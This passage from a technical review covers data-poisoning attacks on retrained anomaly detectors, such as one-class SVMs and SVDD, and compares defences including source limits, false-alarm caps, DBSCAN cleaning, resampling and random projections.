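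The detector started with 250 training requests, used nearest-out replacement and had its radius set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The centre moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, because of the approximations. Even so, the attacker needed to plant only roughly 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the initial number.

So few were enough because the exploits were already close to normal traffic. In a second experiment with 1,000 training requests, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. At these distances, keeping all the old data barely helps: the attacker needs about 196 ideally placed points to get the farthest exploit accepted, instead of 179. The exponential protection in the early analysis matters only for targets at least a radius or so outside the boundary.

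### Limiting the attacker's share of the data

The figures so far assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. On a busy network, normal traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Let p be the attacker's share of the new training points. (Kloft and Laskov call this share ν, but it has nothing to do with the outlier fraction.) Under average-out, once the centre has moved a distance D, each new point changes it on average by

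(p × r − (1 − p) × D)/n.

The first term is the attacker's pull, which is constant. The second is the pull of normal data, which grows with D. They balance when D = r × p/(1 − p), so on average the centre moves no farther than this, however long the attack continues.

| Attacker's share | Farthest average shift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r |
| 10% | 0.11r |
| 15% | 0.18r |
| 50% | 1r |
| 75% | 3r |

This is a much stronger guarantee than making the attack require a lot of effort, because an attacker below the critical share can't succeed just by continuing for longer. An attacker needs a share of at least d/(1 + d) to move the centre by d radii. For the 20 web exploits, Kloft and Laskov calculated critical shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. The share was below 10% for five exploits and at least 13.2% for the other fifteen.

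The calculation agreed closely with simulated attacks. For the most distant exploit, which targeted Microsoft's IIS web server, the calculated critical share was 15.2%, and the simulated attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. For the closest, which targeted a mail server's administration page, the calculated critical share was 5.5%, and the attack succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. The simulations ran for about ten times as many points as the training set held.

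The limit applies to the average position of the centre, but the actual position fluctuates as random normal points arrive. When the attacker's share is 5%, the bound on the variance permits a long-run standard deviation of up to about 0.024r for a training set of 1,000 points and 0.0024r for 100,000. The actual fluctuation may be much smaller. However, the average shift at 5% is 0.053r and the closest exploit lies at 0.058r, so with a small training set, a chance fluctuation could move the centre far enough for the attack to succeed.

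The limit also assumes that the centre of the normal data stays fixed, but detectors are retrained because normal data move. If the data drift towards the attacker's target for reasons unrelated to the attack, the attacker has less distance left to cover.

### Stopping when false alarms rise

Normal points can pull the centre back only if the detector accepts them. As the sphere moves towards the target, normal points on the far side start to fall outside. The detector rejects them and stops learning from them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the sphere moves faster.

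Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to cap the false-alarm rate. If the rate rises above a limit α, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier version. With this cap, the average shift cannot exceed

r × (p + α(1 − p))/((1 − p)(1 − α)).

For an attacker with 5% of the data, the limit is 0.053r at α = 0, 0.058r at α = 0.5% and 0.17r at α = 10%. A loose cap therefore removes most of the protection that comes from limiting the attacker's share. Even a cap of zero allows a shift of rp/(1 − p), so an attacker with a large enough share can reach his target without causing any false alarms. The result assumes that normal data are spread symmetrically around the centre along the line to the target, which may not hold with a Gaussian kernel.

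False alarms are a more useful warning here than when an attacker exhausts the outlier budget. The radius is fixed, so the sphere can cover a new region only by uncovering part of the old one. Kloft and Laskov fix the radius deliberately, because updating it automatically would let an attacker poison it too.

To choose a cap, they recorded the highest false-alarm rate during simulated attacks in which the attacker controlled various shares of the traffic. The detector started at a rate of about 0.1%, and they judged a cap of 0.5% high enough to avoid disrupting normal operation. But they measured the rate on only 500 held-out requests, so three false alarms would exceed the cap. If the operator tested a fresh sample of 500 every day, this would happen by chance about five times a year without any attack. With 10,000 verified normal requests, the operator would expect about 10 false alarms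 at the starting rate and 50 at the cap, a difference that is much easier to detect.

### How much of this applies to SVDD

Kloft and Laskov describe their detector as SVDD with an outlier fraction of 1. The SVDD centre is guaranteed to be the mean only when C is at or below 1/N. When C is larger, the support vectors determine the centre, and points well inside the boundary have no weight. The movement formulas therefore do not apply directly to an ordinary SVDD or one-class SVM.

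Planted points can move the mean of the data much further than they move the SVDD centre. For example, SVDD with a linear kernel and ν = 0.1, fitted to 1,000 normal points spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, has its centre at 0 and accepts everything from −0.9 to 0.9. If an attacker then plants 100 points just inside 0.9 and the operator refits with the same ν, the mean moves by 0.08 but the SVDD centre moves by only 0.005. The right-hand edge stays at about 0.9, so the attack has not extended the accepted region.

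At ν = 0.5 the detector accepts −0.5 to 0.5. If the attacker plants the same number of points just inside 0.5, the centre moves by about 3% of the radius. A high ν spreads the weight over more points and brings the centre closer to the mean. It limits the influence of distant outliers but gives points near the edge more influence.

The attacker has more room in two or more dimensions, where a curved boundary bulges beyond the points it passes through. He can plant points in the bulge and wait for the next fit. How fast he could advance depends on the kernel, ν and the normal data near the edge, and the sphere formulas don't give this speed.

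SVDD and the one-class SVM also recompute the radius or threshold at every fit. If planted points crowd out the normal data in a rolling window, the region can shrink around them and flag ordinary traffic, which an operator would notice. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the points out. Even without an attacker, repeated refitting can shrink the training set. With ν = 0.05, each fit can leave up to 5% of its training points outside the boundary. If the operator deletes those points and refits, the detector can reject another 5% of the rest. After ten such rounds without new data, only about 60% of the original training set may remain.

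Kloft and Laskov's formulas also hold for a mean-centred sphere in a kernel's feature space. They may overstate what the attacker can do there, because the ideal planted point may not be the image of any real data point. The Gaussian kernel also limits how far away a target can be. No image is more than √2 from the centre, so with a radius of 0.6 the attacker never has to move the centre by more than about 1.4 radii. Keeping all the old data is less valuable over such distances than in the 3r example.

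There is less evidence from retrained one-class SVMs. Nelson wrote in 2010 that no one had yet pursued the extension from spheres to one-class SVMs, and Biggio and colleagues noted in 2012 that earlier poisoning studies covered only simple anomaly detectors. Zhang and colleagues ran the tests closest to this attack, planting the malicious traces nearest their detector's boundary. They chose from existing traces, whereas a patient attacker would design new points after each retraining.

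Nelson did test a gradual attack on another kind of detector, which monitored traffic on a backbone network and was retrained every week. It used principal component analysis, which learns the main directions in which data vary. The attacker added traffic and increased the amount by a fixed percentage each week. At 5% or 15% growth, the miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks. At 1% or 2%, the attack took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice. Gradual poisoning can therefore also affect detectors other than mean-centred spheres.

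### Operating a detector that keeps learning

A large training set slows the attack and reduces random movement of the centre, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls most of the new data. A better safeguard is to keep a permanent block of verified normal points. For a mean-centred sphere, the block pulls the centre back as fresh normal traffic does. If it makes up 90% of the training set, an attacker who controls all the rest can move the centre by at most 0.11r. With a 50% block, the attacker can move it by a full radius. The block also slows adaptation, and at 90% the detector follows only a tenth of any genuine change. The operator therefore has to verify new data periodically and renew the block.

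For the part of the training set that changes, random replacement is safer than a rolling window if outsiders can flood the detector with data. Nearest-out is worth considering only when the data vary in a few directions. The web requests varied in too many, with 250 directions needed to capture 99% of their variance.

The most direct way to keep the attacker's share low is to limit how much each source can contribute. Kloft and Laskov did not test such caps, but their bound can be used to set one. Suppose the closest known exploit lies 0.1r outside the boundary, the false-alarm cap is 0.5%, and no source may supply more than 1% of the new training points. An attacker then needs nine sources to get the exploit accepted, because eight can move the centre by only about 0.09r, while nine can move it by 0.104r. The operator should apply the limit to points the detector has accepted, and should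 group sources that one person could easily control, such as addresses on the same network.

The updates themselves should go through a trial before they take effect:

1. Hold new data back until there are enough to measure the false-alarm rate reliably. Kloft and Laskov suggest 24 hours as an example.
2. Apply the source limits and fit a candidate detector, leaving the current one in service.
3. Measure the candidate's false-alarm rate on verified normal points that played no part in training.
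4. Run it on known attacks and variants of them. Barreno and colleagues propose a test set of this kind to reveal poisoning.
5. Measure how far its centre has moved since the last verified version.

If the candidate fails any of these tests, the operator should keep the current detector and examine the new data. If earlier updates may have harmed the current detector, going back to the last verified version is safer.

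Step 5 should not compare the detector with the previous day's, because each daily change can be tiny. A centre that moves by 0.005r a day covers 0.18r in 36 days, enough to reach all 20 web exploits. For a mean-centred sphere, a reasonable limit on movement is half the distance to the closest known exploit, provided the training set is large enough to keep ordinary fluctuations well below that limit. For SVDD and the one-class SVM, the operator can use kernel values to calculate how far the centre or w has moved, but should also monitor the radius or threshold. The tests on known attacks matter more for these two methods, because the accepted region can change considerably while the centre hardly moves.

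An attacker may trip these limits on purpose to stop the detector from learning. As normal behaviour changes, a detector that no longer updates will produce more and more false alarms, and the operators may switch it off. Someone therefore has to review each halt promptly, remove the suspicious data and restart the updates.

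## Choosing defences against deliberate poisoning

Limiting each source's share of the training data and testing every update make poisoning harder, but an attacker may still get some points in. The defender can then try to remove those points, weaken their influence during training, or change the features so that the points matter less. Researchers have tried all three on one-class SVMs, but mostly against attackers who did not know about the defence. An informed attacker could often have planned around it.

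### Screening points by the harm they do

Reject on negative impact looks for planted points by fitting the detector with and without each training point, and discarding any point that lowers accuracy by more than a set amount. Bhargava explains that it cannot catch her attack because the planted points loosen the boundary. This usually reduces false alarms, so the points appear to improve the detector.

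Suppose a validation set has 1,000 normal points and one copy of the target anomaly. If the planted points prevent three false alarms and cause one miss, the detector classifies two more points correctly with them than without, so the screening keeps them. In practice the defender doesn't know the target, so the validation set may not contain it.

Testing one point at a time also misses points that have a combined effect. If an attacker plants one more copy than necessary, the detector still accepts the target after any single copy is removed. The method is slow too, because it refits the detector for every training point.

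### Removing points outside the dense regions

Zhang and colleagues clean their training data with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within the radius is a core point, and core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster. A border point has too few neighbours but joins a cluster because it lies within the radius of a core point. All other points are outliers.

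Their procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each recorded run of a program into a list of how often it made each system call.
2. Run DBSCAN on these lists.
3. If it finds more than one cluster, alert an expert.
4. If it finds only one, delete the outliers and train the one-class SVM on the rest.

Cleaning undid nearly all of the damage from the attacks described earlier. For an attack that adds a user account, accuracy after cleaning stayed at 0.84 however many malicious traces the attacker planted, compared with 0.85 for a detector trained on clean data. On traces from two database programs, cleaning restored the original accuracy. Cleaning would therefore probably reduce accuracy only slightly if the training data were not poisoned, although these results all come from poisoned training sets.

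The choice of distance measure affects accuracy. Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each feature, gave an accuracy of only 0.76 on the same attack, and two other measures performed poorly.

Zhang and colleagues chose the radius and the neighbour count by searching for values that put known normal traces in a single cluster. The same values, 0.3 and 100, suited both of their datasets, so they suggest reusing old settings when no clean data are available. That is reasonable for similar system-call data, but there is little reason to expect old settings to work for payments or network traffic. If the traces used in the search contain anomalies, requiring a single cluster raises the radius until the anomalies fit too.

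An attack with more copies than the outlier budget of νN is certain to defeat a one-class SVM, but the cluster check would trigger an alert if 100 or more copies lay far from the normal data, because they would form a second cluster. The check is less useful when normal activity is varied. The earlier example with ten unrelated kinds of connection would trigger an alert at every training run.

The attackers in these tests knew the detector's parameters, but they chose from existing malicious traces and did not try to evade the clustering. An informed attacker could evade DBSCAN with a radius of 0.3 and a neighbour count of 100. If the target trace lies 0.25 from a core normal trace, copies of it survive as border points. If it lies 0.5 away, the attacker can plant a clump of about 100 traces halfway between the two. These have enough neighbours to become core points and join the normal cluster,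 so copies of the target survive as border points. DBSCAN still finds only one cluster, so nobody gets an alert.

Such a bridge is hard to build. The public dataset provided about 750 normal training traces, so 100 bridging traces would be about 13 for every 100 normal ones, though the tests allowed up to 20 per 100. The attacker would also need programs that produce suitable traces.

### How hard it is to find the planted points

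A defender could avoid choosing a radius by searching directly for the best points to discard. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) prove in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* that this search is intractable in general. Their proof concerns a hard-boundary one-class SVM that must discard the z of its n training points whose removal lets the hyperplane move farthest from the origin. They show that this problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a training set.

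The 3-SAT problem is to set each variable in a list to true or false so that every clause, a group of three terms, contains at least one true term. For each variable, the translation creates two training points directly opposite each other across the origin. No hyperplane can separate both from the origin, so the detector has to discard one, and the one it keeps represents the variable's value. Each clause becomes another point, positioned so that the hyperplane can reach a certain distance from the origin only if the clause has a true term. A fast way of choosing the best points to discard would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

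This result applies to the trimming variants, while the ordinary one-class SVM remains easy to fit. It also concerns the worst case, and real training data may be much easier. Ding and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best distance in time that grows only polynomially with the data and the precision. But because the gap their proof relies on shrinks as the number of variables grows, the proof doesn't exclude a fast algorithm that always gets within, say, 10% of the best distance.

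Ding and colleagues then turn to DBSCAN and prove that its largest cluster is exactly the clean data, with constant probability, under these conditions:

- The clean points are independent draws from one connected region with a smooth boundary.
- Every planted point lies more than a distance δ from that region, and DBSCAN's radius is δ.
- There are fewer planted points than clean ones.
- The clean points are dense enough that every ball of radius δ inside the region contains more than the required number of neighbours.

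This theorem applies to sets of points in general, so it covers one-class training data as well as either class of a two-class problem. To meet the density condition, the number of clean points must grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. The required number includes a factor of (D/δ)^(2ρ), where D is the width of the region and ρ is the intrinsic dimension. If the region is ten times as wide as δ, this factor is 10,000 in two dimensions and 10 billion in five. Ding and colleagues think the bound is probably too conservative, because it guarantees the removal of every planted point.

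An attacker would most likely break the condition on distance. Ding and colleagues argue that planted points are usually far from the clean data because flipping a point's label leaves it on the wrong side of the margin between two classes, but a one-class detector has no labels to flip. The web exploits that Kloft and Laskov studied were already close to normal traffic, and an attacker could plant points even closer.

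To use DBSCAN in practice, Ding and colleagues adjust the radius until the largest cluster contains all but z points, where z is the number of planted points. The user still has to guess z, because the contamination rate is unknown. If the guess is too high, the procedure discards normal data, and if it is too low, planted points remain.

The experiments used only two-class SVMs. On three real datasets with 4% to 10% of the data poisoned, DBSCAN kept accuracy considerably higher than the other defences. On artificial data, sanitisers based on nearest neighbours and on each point's loss detected the poisoned points very poorly, with F1 scores below 0.1.

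Ding and colleagues took one of their attacks from a 2018 paper by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang about breaking sanitisation, but they do not describe adapting it to DBSCAN. Attacks planned around a sanitiser can be very effective. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes two attacks designed to evade a sanitiser that used a sphere to remove 15% of the training points. One succeeded 91% of the time at 15% contamination. The classifier was logistic regression, so the 91% figure does not carry over to one-class SVMs.

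### Resampling near the boundary

Bhargava leaves the planted points in the data and tries to dilute their effect. She begins with bagging, which trains several detectors on random samples of the data and combines their votes. With ten detectors and samples of 80% to 95% of the data, drawn with replacement, the combined detector's probability of catching the target anomaly was usually only 0.1 to 0.3.

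Random sampling doesn't help much because, on average, it preserves the ratio of planted points to the outlier budget. It also rarely removes all the planted points. If there are four of them, an 80% sample excludes all four only about 4% of the time.

Her own version samples fewer points near the boundary, where an attacker who wants to plant as few points as possible tends to put them:

1. Fit a one-class SVM to all the data and rank the training points by how far their scores are from the threshold.
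2. Sample the 15 closest points at a rate of 70% and the rest at 99%.
3. Fit a detector to the sample, repeat to get ten detectors, and combine their votes.

| Data | Detection probability, bagging | Detection probability, boundary resampling | False-alarm rate before the attack | False-alarm rate with boundary resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 0.2–0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
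| Back | 0–0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Ipsweep | 0.1–0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Nmap | 0–0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Neptune | 0.1–0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Teardrop | 0.2–0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Yahoo service metrics | 0.1–0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Thyroid disease | 0.2–0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| CICIDS2017 traffic | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0% | 5.6% |

Detection improves substantially, but the average false-alarm rate rises from 1.3% to 3.2%. On a network with a million normal connections a day, that is about 19,000 more false alerts a day. Bhargava gives no separate figures for resampling clean data, but false alarms would probably rise there too, because the points closest to the boundary would all be normal.

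Raising ν might work as well as resampling for a similar number of false alarms. By the idealised count from earlier, an attacker facing 700 clean points at ν = 0.03 needs 11 copies of the target if the normal points are nearly identical, and 5 if their average similarity is 0.25. Bhargava's optimised attack planted four points on average. She did not compare resampling with a higher ν, so it is unclear whether resampling is worth the added complexity.

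Bhargava also tuned the defence to this attack. Sampling 70% of 15 points removes about four, which matches the average number planted, but a real defender would not know that number. An attacker who knows the method can plant more points near the boundary or place them farther away, where the defence keeps 99% of them. Bhargava tested the defence only against the optimised attack, although her heuristic attack plants points farther out than the target and needs only 6.3 points on average.

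### Random projections

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2019), in *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks*, change the features instead. Their attacker disguises real anomalies by moving each one 40% to 70% of the way towards the centre of the normal data, then plants them in the training set, where they make up 5% of the points. The anomalies used to test the detector are disguised in the same way.

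The defence draws many random projections, each of which combines the original features into a smaller number of new ones. It scores each projection with a compactness index:

compactness = (distance from the origin to the centre of the projected data) / (average distance of the projected points from that centre)

If a projection's centre is 10 units from the origin and its points are on average 2 units from the centre, its index is 5. A projection with distances of 8 and 1 has an index of 8. The defence keeps the projection with the highest index, applies a cosine transformation that approximates the Gaussian kernel, and fits a linear one-class SVM. The compact projection is meant to mask the disguised anomalies among the normal data. Because the projections are random, the attacker also can't easily work out which features the detector uses.

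Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this on images, with one class as normal and another as the anomaly:

| Images | Normal class | Anomaly class | Fall in miss rate under attack | Change in F-score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 0 | 7.25 points | 8% higher |
| CIFAR-10 | Airplanes | Trucks | 9.75 points | 1% higher |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 9 | 8 | 24.87 points | 2% lower |

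The falls in miss rate are printed with a percent sign, with no indication of whether they are percentage points or relative changes. They are almost certainly percentage points, because the three figures match differences of 58, 78 and 199 decisions out of 800. Each test set had 200 anomalies, and the attack had four levels of disguise, which makes 800 decisions. The abstract gives a lower maximum gain of 13.5%, with no explanation for the difference.

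The projections did little harm on clean data in these tests. However, without an attack, the mean-centred detector from Kloft and Laskov had a lower miss rate than the defended SVM, by 7.91% on MNIST and 1.2% on CIFAR-10. Under each of three attack methods, the defended SVM missed fewer anomalies than the other one-class detectors.

Whether the projections protect against poisoning itself is less clear. When the test anomalies were disguised, training on poisoned instead of clean data lowered the F-score by at most 1%. The disguise may therefore have caused many of the misses, and part of the projections' gain may come from recognising disguised anomalies better.

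The theory adds little reassurance. Weerasinghe and colleagues prove that a clean fit's weight vector is at most 1.5√r longer than a poisoned fit's, where r is the number of projected features. But this bound holds whatever the attacker does, because the weights sum to 1 and no cosine exceeds 1, so no weight vector can be longer than √r. A 2018 extended abstract by Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines*, reports measured lengths about 6% below the bound, but those lengths were in the thousands, so they must use a different scaling from the proof.

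Weerasinghe and colleagues chose ν and the kernel width by a grid search on clean data, then kept them fixed under attack. This allows a fair comparison of the plain and defended detectors at that setting, but a defender who has only contaminated data cannot repeat the search.

In a simulated radio network, the grid search gave ν = 0.13, which allowed up to 13% of the training points to be outliers, more than twice the 5% that were poisoned. The published results don't show whether the projections would still help an operator who guessed ν = 0.01, which allows far fewer outliers. An operator with enough clean data for a grid search could also train on those data directly, or keep them as a permanent block in the training set. Both papers also wrongly describe ν as a lower limit on the fraction of outliers, when it is an upper limit, so their descriptions are unreliable for choosing its value.

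Weerasinghe and colleagues use a game to model an attacker who responds to the defence. The attacker chooses how strongly to disguise the anomalies, and the defender chooses how many features to keep. On MNIST, keeping 20% of the features was best whatever the attacker did. In the radio simulation, keeping 40% was best, but other choices lowered the defender's F-score by at most 0.04.

The attacker in this game never learns the projection and cannot design points to exploit the compactness index. A real attacker could try, because the index is computed from the whole training set, including the planted points. He would not know the random draws, but he could simulate many of them and look for points that favour projections in which his target looks normal.

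### Bounded losses under attack

Bounded losses should help against deliberate poisoning because they remove the influence of distant points, but there is little evidence that they do so in one-class SVMs. Chen and colleagues tested capped losses on noise that did not come from an attacker who took the cap into account. Ding and colleagues did attack an SVM that used the rescaled hinge loss, but it was a two-class SVM, and cleaning the data with DBSCAN worked better than changing the loss.

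The ten-point SVDD example, with a linear kernel and ν = 0.1, suggests what an attacker could do. Plain SVDD accepts even a single attack point at 100. With slack capped at 100, the best sphere still rejects the attack point when there are eight copies of it. With nine copies, enclosing them and excluding the normal data gives a lower objective value.

But if the attacker plants one point at 20 instead, the accepted range grows from 0–8 to 0–20. Including that point adds 84 to the squared radius, which is less than the penalty of 100 for excluding it. A bounded loss can therefore protect strongly against distant copies but still leave the detector open to a gradual attack.

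Recent work has not filled this gap. The plain one-class SVM held up well in the tests by Ozbek and colleagues, but it faced no optimised attack and used none of these defences. Its F1 fell only slightly, but from a modest starting point, since it missed 29% of attack records even with clean training data. A detector based on a trimmed estimate of the data's centre and spread, which should resist outliers by design, lost up to 0.126 in F1, nearly twice as much as the SVM. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents a defence for kernel SVMs against false labels but does not address points planted in one-class training data.

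### Comparing defences on one's own data

Published results can help an operator choose which defence to try, but they cover attacks that are too different to support a ranking of defences. A fair comparison starts with a plain one-class SVM trained at several values of ν. If a defence has a false-alarm rate of 3% on verified normal data, the operator should compare it with a plain SVM that has the same rate. Otherwise the defence may look good only because it tightens the boundary.

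The defence also has to be part of the attack simulation described earlier, so the operator should repeat the cleaning, resampling or projection at every refit. Besides plain copies of the target, the test should include points chosen to get past the defence:

| Defence | Points to plant in the test |
|---|---|
| DBSCAN cleaning | Copies within the radius of normal points, and clumps that bridge the gap to the target |
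| Boundary resampling | Outliers farther from the boundary than the target, and more points than the defence expects |
| Random projections | Points that win a high compactness index for projections that hide the target |
| Bounded loss | Points just close enough that excluding them costs more than including them |

DBSCAN is usually the best defence to try first when normal data form one dense group. It had the smallest measured drawback in these studies, and its alert for a second cluster lets staff inspect a suspicious group before training. The neighbour count should be well above the number of points one source can contribute, so that no single source can easily build a bridge. This makes the source limits from the previous section more valuable, because an attacker then needs many sources for every step towards the target.

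Boundary resampling makes sense only if it works better than raising ν and staff can handle the extra alerts. Random projections are worth testing on data with many features, but only if the operator has enough verified data to choose ν.
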